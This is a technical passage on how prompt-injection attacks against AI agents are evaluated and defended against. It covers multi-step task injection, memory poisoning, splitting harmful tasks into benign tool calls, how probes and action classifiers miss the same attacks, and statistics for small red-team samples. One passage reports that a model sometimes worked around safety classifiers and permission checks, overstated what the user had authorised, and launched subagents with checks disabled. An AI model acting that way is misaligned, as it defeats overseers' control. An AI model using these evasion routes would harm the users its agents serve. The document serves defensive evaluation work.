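*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks made of many steps, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. In one type, task injection, the attacker divides a harmful goal into smaller actions and plants text in several places that the agent will read. The planted text also suggests harmless intermediate actions, which make the harmful ones look like a natural part of the user's task.

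The table compares this attack with a standard injection that states the whole goal at once. The last column covers the multi-step attack when an input probe scanned the tool results.

| Agent's model | Single injection | Attack in several steps | Several steps, with input probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
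| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.1's result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests with one planted instruction. The longer attack succeeded about ten times as often as the single instruction, whose 2.1% success rate would on its own suggest that the model is nearly immune. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two rates were almost the same.

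The longer attack was also adaptive, while the single injection used a fixed message, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the amount of optimisation separately, and found that the number of steps mattered more. Task injection succeeded about 80% of the time against GPT-4o when the attacker had up to five turns, and levelled off at about 90% against Qwen-3 after three turns. Part of this rise is expected, because an attack that needs several planted texts can't succeed before the agent has read them.

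Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single injections don't reliably stop longer attacks. In their results, however, the probe cut the success rate of task injection by more than half on every model where the attack worked at all. Dividing an attack into parts doesn't hide it from a probe if the parts still look like instructions. But Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who optimise against such detectors can usually get past them.

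The probe was much less effective against memory poisoning, in which planted text enters the agent's long-term memory and influences a later task. It lowered the attack success rate only from 51.3% to 38.5% on GPT-5.1, and from 38.8% to 32.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's 0% attack success rate for task injection therefore doesn't extend to attacks through its memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also vulnerable when a malicious user split a harmful task into tool calls that each looked benign. This succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 27.2% for attempts to persuade the agent to do the whole task. These attacks aren't indirect injections, but they show that a model can resist an openly harmful request and still carry it out in pieces.

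*AgentCanary* (2026) tested attacks that unfold over several sessions through apparently harmless operations. These attacks were the second most effective type in its benchmark, and many agents that seemed safe at each step were still compromised overall.

Longer tests don't always produce higher attack success rates. Asif and colleagues tested 13 models in interactions averaging 14.7 turns, with attacks from both users and outside content. The share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3, and some failures appeared only after several safe steps. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse in the Trajectory Labs injection test, so the kind of attack can matter more than the length of the interaction.

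Defences that track where information came from should be less sensitive to the number of steps, because spreading an attack over several messages, like rewording it, doesn't change where a value comes from. *ROPE* (2026) introduced one such defence, also called ROPE, and tested it against AgentLAB's task injection in AgentDojo's environments. No attack succeeded on any of the three models. In the same test, MELON also kept the attack success rate at or below 0.4%, but agents protected by it completed only 14% to 27% of their tasks while under attack.

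### The August 2026 report on auto mode

Anthropic cited the Trajectory Labs result of no successes in 720 attempts when it announced auto mode as Claude Code's default in August 2026. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a multi-step attack outside the tested set that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later that month. He said it had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs.

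Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger takes this to mean that the classifier was never required to catch chains of steps that each look harmless. He argues that real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

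The reply is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, which warned that auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk", and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. As reported, the reply explains only what Anthropic promises, not how often attacks of this kind would get through.

Both results can be true. The zero success rate comes from 72 scenarios whose attacks Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older model. Rehberger developed one attack, in three variants, for this target and reported it because it worked. Five runs of each variant are too few to give a precise success rate, but they show that such an attack exists.

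The average attack success rate could have been reassuringly low even if the suite had included this attack. Suppose Trajectory Labs had added it as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in seven of ten runs. The overall success rate would have been seven in 730, or just under 1%, although an attacker who used it would have succeeded 70% of the time.

Rehberger's figure isn't a general success rate for attacks on auto mode either. It leaves out the approaches a researcher tries and abandons before finding one that works, and he describes his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The abandoned approaches matter less to a victim, who faces only the version that works. When Jain and colleagues replayed the attack sequences from successful contests against the same model, 67% of the replays succeeded again.

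## What a second safeguard adds and how safeguards affect one another

Auto mode combines an input probe with an action classifier so that either can stop an attack the other misses. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic argues that an attack "would have to defeat both independently" because the probe checks what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out.

This is true in the sense that the probe and the classifier make separate decisions, and an attack has to get past both. A much stronger claim would be that attacks that get past the probe are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. Statisticians call this independence. Without it, one cannot multiply the two average failure rates to find how often both fail.

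### The chance of getting past both

The general formula doesn't assume independence:

P(past both) = P(past the probe) × P(past the classifier | past the probe)

The vertical bar means "given that". Auto mode's probe only adds a warning, so an attack counts as getting past the probe if the agent follows the planted instruction, whether the probe missed the attack or the agent ignored the warning.

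The second factor can be much larger than the classifier's average miss rate. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks face both safeguards. Most are obvious, but 100 resemble ordinary work.

| Attacks | Number | Get past the probe | Would get past the classifier alone | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 900 | 45 (5%) | 9 (1%) | fewer than 1 |
| Resembling ordinary work | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 40 |
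| All | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) | 59 (5.9%) | about 40 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates, 12.5% for the probe and 5.9% for the classifier, predicts that about seven attacks will get past both. The actual number is about 40, because the probe has already removed most of the attacks that the classifier is good at catching. The classifier misses 32% of those that remain, more than five times its average. The two safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, even though neither influences the other in this example.

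A vague request from the user, such as one to deal with everything on a list, could weaken two safeguards at once. Ma and colleagues found that attackers did much better against a filter when the user left the choice of action open. Anthropic's classifier tends to fail by interpreting the user's words as permitting more than they do.

An attacker who can practise on the whole product creates a stronger dependence between the safeguards, because they will discard any attack that either one stops and use one that has already passed both. The average miss rate of either safeguard is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack the victim faces will get through.

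The two safeguards are also connected through the agent, because a hijacked agent writes the action that the classifier judges. Anthropic acknowledged in March that an injection that hijacks the agent has a chance of getting past the classifier too. After a block, the agent may propose another action, but auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If the classifier missed each proposal with an independent probability of 5.7%, its March miss rate for synthetic data theft, at least one of three proposals would get through about 16% of the time (1 − 0.943³).

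Agents sometimes work around safeguards even without an attacker. During internal use of Fable 5.1's underlying model, Anthropic found that in rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, the model was trying to complete the user's task.

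There are also reasons to expect the second factor to be small. The classifier doesn't receive the planted text, so wording that makes the probe miss an attack can't directly make the classifier miss it. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone. This is plausible for attacks such as password theft, where the action itself conflicts with the user's request.

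One drawback of this separation is that the classifier in the March design didn't receive the probe's warning either. A slightly suspicious web page followed by a slightly suspicious action could get past both safeguards, although the page and the action together might have justified a block.

### Two safeguards judging the same commands

Measuring the second factor requires knowing how both safeguards judged the same attacks. Anthropic published results of this kind in August, though for a different pair of safeguards, auto mode and a human reviewer. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. They refused 143 of the commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053.

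Anthropic used the study to show that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, but the results also show how far the two overlap. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%). They were therefore less likely to refuse a dangerous command if auto mode had missed it. If the two had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

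Requiring both to approve each command would thus have reduced misses from 116 to 110. This isn't evidence about the probe, and the commands didn't come from injections. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the overlap. Still, two safeguards as different as a person and a language model failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

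### Apollo Research's test of the classifier

Apollo Research spent two weeks testing how often the classifier alone fails. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the work a pilot with three methods. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks for monitors, and carried out dynamic tests with harmful actions that the monitored agent hadn't chosen itself. According to Anthropic, the synthetic attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats.

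Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. Apollo Research then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the two sets combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

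These figures roughly agree. Of 1,000 attacks, a classifier with a 12% miss rate lets 120 through. Catching half of them leaves 60, and missing 2% of the 880 previously caught adds about 18, for a total of 78, or 7.8%. The reported 7% is slightly lower, perhaps because of rounding or because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks in either set or the miss rate for the held-out set alone, which would be the better estimate.

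The held-out test is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it had seen. But Apollo Research supplied both sets of attacks, so the result may not extend to attackers who use quite different methods.

The newly missed attacks also limit how far this kind of hardening can go. When the classifier misses 12% of attacks, catching half of those outweighs missing 2% of the attacks it used to catch. But if another round had the same proportions and started from a miss rate below about 4%, it would add more misses than it removed.

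Apollo Research describes trade-offs that help explain why improving one aspect of a defence can worsen another. A monitor needs enough context to judge an action, but too much context exposes it to injection, costs more and can make its judgements worse. Timing is also a trade-off, because blocking early stops some harmless work, but waiting leaves the monitor fewer chances to act.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo Research built the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be lower for that reason. It could also be higher, since the classifier's March version missed 17% of real overeager actions, which are less malicious but easier to mistake for what the user wanted. An attacker who adapted to the hardened classifier might also get more than 7% of attacks past it.

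The 7% is an average for the classifier alone, because Apollo Research inserted the harmful actions into recorded sessions, where no planted text had to get past the probe or hijack the agent. It is therefore not the second factor in the formula either. To estimate that factor, Apollo Research would have had to collect attacks that got past the probe and hijacked the agent, then count how many of the resulting actions the classifier allowed.

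### How much the probes stop

Gray Swan's coding tests from September include results with the probes on and off, so they can be used to estimate what the probes contribute. Dividing the attack success rate with probes by the rate without them roughly estimates the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed when the probes are on. For Opus 5 with thinking, the stronger attacker's success rate was 18.21% with probes and 90.93% without, so that share was about 20%. The table gives this ratio for each model and both attackers, calculated from Anthropic's results.

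| Model | Survived the probes, earlier attacker | Survived the probes, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 15% | 20% |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 12% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 22% | 23% |
| Fable 5, thinking | 25% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 30% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 133% | 93% |

These ratios are only estimates, because each one compares two separate runs and doesn't follow individual attacks through the probes. The 133% comes from the earlier attacker, which succeeded about 12 times in 8,000 attempts on Sonnet 5 with thinking off, and about 16 times once the probes were on. The probes probably didn't help the attacker, since chance alone could produce that difference with so few successes. The stronger attacker succeeded far more often, so its ratios are more stable.

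The probes stopped about four fifths of the stronger attacker's successful attacks on Opus 5, but only about a fifth on Sonnet 5 with thinking. They lowered the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 15.76%. If they had stopped four fifths of the successful attacks there too, the rate would have fallen to about 4%.

One explanation is that Sonnet 5's training and the probes stop many of the same attacks. Sonnet 5 already resists most attacks, and the few that succeed may also be hard for a probe to recognise. This would match the invented example, with the agent's training as the first safeguard and the probe as the second. But the models may also differ in how well they respond to the probe's warning, and the attacker may have used different texts against each model. The share of attacks that the probes flagged would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic reports only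 how many attacks succeeded.

Adding the probes also changed which model the stronger attacker succeeded against least often, from Sonnet 5 with thinking to Fable 5.1 (12.80% with probes). A customer who picks the model that does best on its own and then adds a probe may therefore not get the safest combination.

The probes mainly delayed the stronger attacker, even where they stopped most attempts. If every scenario had been equally difficult, the attacker would have needed about 5.5 attempts on average to succeed against Opus 5 with the probes on, and 1.1 without them.

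The probes helped less in most of the tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen. With probes, the share of attempts that succeeded fell only from 2.50% to 1.93% for Fable 5 and from 3.57% to 3.29% for Opus 5 without thinking. The rates didn't change for Fable 5.1 or for Opus 5 with thinking, but they were already below 0.2%. Sonnet 5 without thinking was the exception, with a drop from 4.86% to 1.04%. A probe's benefit in one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict its benefit in another.

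None of these figures includes the action classifier. Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker's 18.21% success rate would fall to about 1% if the classifier missed 5.7% of the remaining attacks, but only to about 6% if it missed 32%, as in the invented example. The published results don't show which miss rate is closer to the real one.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Adding a second check can't make an attack more likely to succeed if everything else stays the same. But a safeguard can also switch which model does the work, and in September Anthropic reported that such a switch had made some of its agents easier to hijack.

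When Fable 5.1's cyber classifier detects a possible cyberattack, the request falls back to the older Opus 4.8, which lets the user keep working while limiting access to the newer model's abilities. But in a coding session, a planted instruction to steal data or damage a system may look like the misuse the classifier is designed to catch, so the attack itself can probably cause the switch to the older model.

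The attack success rate for such a product is a weighted average:

overall rate = *f* × *r*(older model) + (1 − *f*) × *r*(newer model)

Here *f* is the share of requests that fall back, and each *r* is one model's attack success rate on the requests it answers. In the stronger attacker's run against Fable 5.1 without probes, *f* was about 64%, and *r* was zero for the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The overall attack success rate of 56.87% therefore implies that attacks succeeded in roughly 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

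The misuse safeguard had weakened the defence against injection by replacing a model that resisted these attacks with one that usually didn't. The earlier attacker's results show the same pattern, with success in 9.77% of the requests that fell back and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

Fable 5.1 might not have resisted every attack if it had answered all the requests, because those the cyber classifier diverted may have contained the more dangerous injections. Anthropic could check this by running the same model against the same attacks with the cyber classifier off. The stronger attacker also succeeded against Fable 5 and Opus 5 directly, so the fallback isn't the only weakness in this group of models.

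The browser tests show a similar pattern. With the injection safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About 17% of those attempts succeeded, compared with just under 1% when no fallback occurred. A separate biology classifier caused another 5% of attempts to fall back to Opus 5, and one of those succeeded. The sessions that fell back may also have involved harder scenarios, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

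Auto mode stopped all the browser attacks on Fable 5.1, including those that came through a fallback. One attack on Fable 5 still succeeded with auto mode on, again after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the fallback appeared harmless. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs (0.06%) when Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 and in four of 5,471 (0.07%) when it didn't. This is probably because the benchmark's fixed attacks rarely work on Opus 4.8 either, so switching to it adds little risk. The two models differed greatly only when the attacker was strong enough to hijack Opus 4.8. A company that had tested the fallback only on this benchmark could have concluded that it was safe.

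Anthropic found a similar effect outside prompt injection. In its automated behaviour tests, Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned with its fallbacks to older models than without them, because the older models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

Each of the simple remedies has a drawback. Refusing blocked requests outright would avoid sending them to the weaker model, but every false alarm would then interrupt the user's work. Falling back to a newer model could help. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. But Opus 5.5 also matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on cyber tasks, so using it as the fallback could defeat the purpose of diverting the blocked requests.

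Another option is to trigger the classifier less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still hands blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. If the share of fallbacks in the stronger coding test also fell by 60%, from 64% to about 26%, and nothing else changed, the attack success rate without probes would drop from 57% to about 23%. The actual improvement could be much smaller, because the classifier may still react to most planted instructions even if it raises fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

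## What small samples can and cannot show

Trajectory Labs counted no successful attacks on auto mode in 720 attempts, while Johann Rehberger counted three or four successes in every five runs of his own attack. Each count only estimates a true success rate. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with an observed count, usually at 95% confidence. For many published results on model-side defences, that range is wider than the number of attempts suggests, because many attempts repeat the same few tests.

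### The upper bound when nothing succeeds

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives:

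95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the underlying result in 1983.

For 720 attempts the bound is about 0.4%. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 1% would have produced a clean result less than once in a thousand tests, while a true rate of 0.2% would have done so about a quarter of the time. The test therefore cannot exclude a rate of 0.2%.

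The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that people often misread it as the probability that this particular rate is below 0.4%. A Bayesian calculation does give that probability, but it needs an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If it treats all rates as equally plausible, the bound is almost the same.

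The formula also works in reverse, to find how many trials a claim needs.

| Claim about the true rate | Independent trials needed with no success | Needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A tester can therefore choose the size of a test before running it. For example, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, plans a few hundred runs for each condition to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

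### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten tests

The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. Repeating the same attack on the same task adds information only if the model's random choices can change the outcome. Suppose 3% of possible scenarios contain an attack that always works. A random set of 72 scenarios would miss all of these about 11% of the time, whether the tester ran each scenario once or a thousand times. A set of 720 different scenarios would almost certainly include some.

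Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the upper bound from 0.4% to 4.1%. The 4.1% bound applies to the share of scenarios in which ten attempts would produce at least one success. The average success rate per attempt can't exceed that share, so 4.1% is also a cautious upper bound on that rate. The 0.4% bound would be valid only if two runs of one scenario were no more alike than runs of two different scenarios.

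Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because the three Claude models that Anthropic reported on all faced the same 72 scenarios.

Repeated runs measure how reliably a defence holds in one scenario, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. If all ten attacks fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If it were 5%, all ten would fail about 60% of the time, yet an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

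*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, estimates the chance of success within *k* attempts by calculating the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded attempts that contain a success. With one success in ten recorded attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 50%. The method cannot estimate the chance of success over more attempts than the tester made.

Adaptive attacks need a different unit of counting because each attempt builds on the ones before it. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack, with a fixed budget, as one trial. By that count, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against each filter made about 80 trials, one per scenario, though it could use up to 800 queries in each scenario, or 64,000 in total.

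In the July browser test, no attack on Opus 5 with auto mode on succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate. For the 110 scenarios of the September version, the bound is 2.7%. One attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in July, which raises its bound to only 3.6%. The evidence for the two models is therefore similar, even though only Opus 5 had a perfect score.

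Supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios are vulnerable would take 299 independent scenarios with no successful attacks. That is more than twice as many scenarios as the browser suite has and about four times as many as Trajectory Labs used. AgentDojo has 629 test cases, but many share a user task or an attacker goal, so they are not independent either.

### Measuring how much the attempts overlap

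When some attacks succeed, testers can measure how strongly results cluster within scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a method from the social sciences for this. The method starts from the standard error, which is how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new questions. For a success rate *p* over *N* independent attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

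The clustered version adds a term for attempts in the same group. For every pair of results from the same group, the tester multiplies their differences from the overall average. The product is positive when both results are above the average or both are below it. The sum of these products, divided by *N*², is the amount by which clustering increases the squared standard error.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary tests of ability. The clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the usual one. The 1.88 came from a maths test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions translated into several languages, a structure much like that of 72 scenarios run ten times each.

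Opus 5's results in the July browser test show a similar effect. Without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.7%) succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of 2.7% to 4.8%. Anthropic hasn't published how the 48 successes were divided among the 11 scenarios, but under any possible division the clustered standard error is 2.0 to 2.9 times the usual one, which widens the interval to at least 1.6% to 5.8%. The 1,290 attempts therefore give no more information about the average than about 310 independent ones would, and possibly only as much as 150. Sonnet 5's few successes were spread more widely across scenarios, so its clustered standard error is only 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual one.

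If the Trajectory Labs attempts overlapped as much as Opus 5's did, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to between 84 and 172 independent ones. The upper bound would then be between 1.7% and 3.5%. These figures are rough because the two tests used different scenarios and safeguards.

The overlap in the Trajectory Labs test can't be measured directly because no attack succeeded. When every result is the same, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. *Cortex* warns that a zero-width interval like this isn't evidence of certainty. When no attack succeeds, it is safer to base a bound on the number of scenarios.

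### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic's 17% false-negative rate for overeager actions comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic says the set is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but it was presumably nine, the only whole number out of 52 that rounds to 17%. The 6.6% it reports for the fast stage matches no whole number out of 52, however, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

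The classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% for its miss rate. OpenAI's figure of 9.7% for Auto-review lies inside this range. So even if the two companies had tested their products on comparable actions, the results wouldn't show which product misses fewer.

The sample is large enough for some conclusions. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3% if the attempts were independent. This doesn't overlap with the interval for overreach, so the classifier is probably worse at catching overreach than at catching the kind of data theft Anthropic generated.

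These intervals use the Wilson method. The more familiar method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable when there are few results or the rate is near zero or one. For four successes in five runs, it gives a range of 45% to 115%, and for zero successes, it gives 0% to 0%.

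Miller recommends the familiar method for tests with a large number of questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues against it for fewer than a few hundred. In simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have. Injection suites with 14 to 129 scenarios are small enough that the familiar method is unreliable. The interval for Opus 5's browser result above uses that method, so its limits are approximate.

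### Three successes in five runs

Rehberger's counts, reported by The Next Web, come from five runs of each variant. For so few runs, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method is best, as it is more cautious than Wilson's. It gives an interval of about 15% to 95% for three successes in five, and about 28% to 99% for four in five. Pooling the variants gives 10 or 11 successes in 15 and a range somewhere between 38% and 92%, but this assumes that all three variants work equally often.

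Five runs therefore cannot establish how often the attack works, but they can refute a claim that it practically never does. If its true success rate were 1%, three or more successes would occur in only about one in 100,000 sets of five runs. Rehberger may have tried many attacks and reported only the best, but such selection is unlikely to explain the result. Even with a thousand different attacks that each worked 1% of the time, the chance that any of them would succeed at least three times in five is only about 1%.

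The 720 failed attempts can't show that no attack works, because an untested one might. According to Kaur, if a testing procedure would wrongly report a success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 1/ε. A 1% rate of false successes therefore means a hundredfold increase in those odds. A test with no successes barely changes the odds that a rare failure exists, however many trials it includes.

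The comparison changes when the question is how often failures happen. Kaur gives the example of using 520 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. A run with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. A run with one failure is also more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, while a run with one failure is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

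By the same formula, 72 scenarios without a successful attack favour a success rate of 2% over one of 4% by a factor of 4.4. They favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.04, which is almost no evidence. The Trajectory Labs result is therefore a good reason to doubt that attacks like those in the suite often succeed against auto mode, but not a reason to think that successes are extremely rare.

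A stronger attacker can make a small test much more informative. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a weak defence and 10% of the time against a strong one. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the defence is strong rise ninefold. With prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time against a weak defence and 0.05% against a strong one, it would take about 4,400 failures in a row to get the same evidence. But a stronger attacker only helps if it succeeds much less often against strong defences than against weak ones, so a campaign that beats both 90% of the time would not show which kind was being tested.

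### Differences that may be chance

In the September test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5 with thinking. Opus 5's rate was two and a half times as high, but Anthropic treats the difference as indistinguishable from noise.

If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successful attacks would be as likely to occur against one as against the other, and a split of five to two or more uneven would occur about 45% of the time. If no attacks had succeeded against one model, at least six would have had to succeed against the other for the difference to pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

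Clustering weakens the comparison further. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one scenario, while the two on Fable 5.1 came from two scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by number of successful attempts but worse by number of scenarios with a success, and the suite had only 14 scenarios.

Small counts provide equally weak evidence that two rates are the same. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1's fallbacks to an older model do not reduce robustness on the Gray Swan benchmark. But with only five successful attacks in total, the data are compatible with fallback runs being about eight times as likely to be hijacked, even before allowing for clustering.

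This problem also affects evaluations outside security. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a reanalysis of a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Testers can learn more from the same scenarios by pairing the results. Some scenarios are hard for every model, so Miller advises comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. The plan in *ANI-Gamut* is to replay the same faults under each condition and count the cases in which only one condition leads to damage.

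In July, browser tests ran the same 129 scenarios on Opus 5 with and without safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. If the safeguards made no difference, a scenario that broke in only one configuration would be equally likely to break in either, and the chance that all 11 would break only without the safeguards would be one in 2,048. The suite is therefore large enough to show that the safeguards stop some of these attacks, but too small to show that the remaining success rate is below 1%.

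In September, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in two of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, chance would still produce this pattern one time in four. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode either, but only the Opus 5 result is good evidence that auto mode helped.

### Attackers don't choose at random

All of these intervals are calculated as if the tested scenarios were a random sample from a larger population. Miller states this assumption explicitly, imagining that a test's questions come from an unseen, unlimited supply of similar ones. No such supply exists for prompt injection. People choose a suite's scenarios and attacks for practical reasons, and a real attacker looks for whatever works.

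These choices can bias a result in either direction. In Anthropic's browser suite, the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the attacks target an older model, which may make the test easier.

An interval around one attacker's success rate can't show how often a stronger attacker would succeed. In Gray Swan's coding tests, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5, which gives an interval of about 2.3% to 3.1% if the attempts are treated as independent. The stronger attacker succeeded 90.93% of the time in the same scenarios. More attempts by the earlier attacker would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the stronger attacker's rate.

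Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* gives another example, from a competition that Jain and colleagues ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Each of 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending one. The public round had roughly 94,000 contests but only ten scenarios. When the organisers moved to 21 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, one team fell at least 13 places and another rose at least 13. The team that fell had built its attacker to recognise the type of scenario and respond with a specialised attack, while the team that rose had used a general method. The large number of contests made the results on the first ten scenarios very precise, but for these two teams those results were a poor guide to performance on new scenarios.

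### Thousands of attacks may be a few attacks reworded

The number of attacks in a test can also overstate their variety. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the attacks that developers collect to train their agents. The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks, with at least one on 69% of the tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282, with at least one on 33%.

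The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. For each copy, they reported the result of the most successful attack. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with an attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other.

That gap is 19 tasks against 11 in a small test, as *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out. The researchers had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model was undefended. If the two results are treated as separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers repeated the comparison with another training method and another model. The larger collection did worse in two of these three further comparisons and better in one,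 but only by one or two tasks each time. The training results alone are therefore suggestive at best.

In a second, more informative measurement, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring tactics. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated set. If a collection of attacks kept gaining new tactics, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine stages.

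Both tools include rules meant to encourage variety, but the rules measure differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a tactic that already works. He et al. built an attacker that earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the current list of tactics doesn't explain. Its score reached about 0.60, though the comparison somewhat favours this attacker because its reward used the same kind of score.

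Models trained on the new tool's attacks resisted much better. Attackers that revised their text over roughly 250 attempts per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. With so few tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

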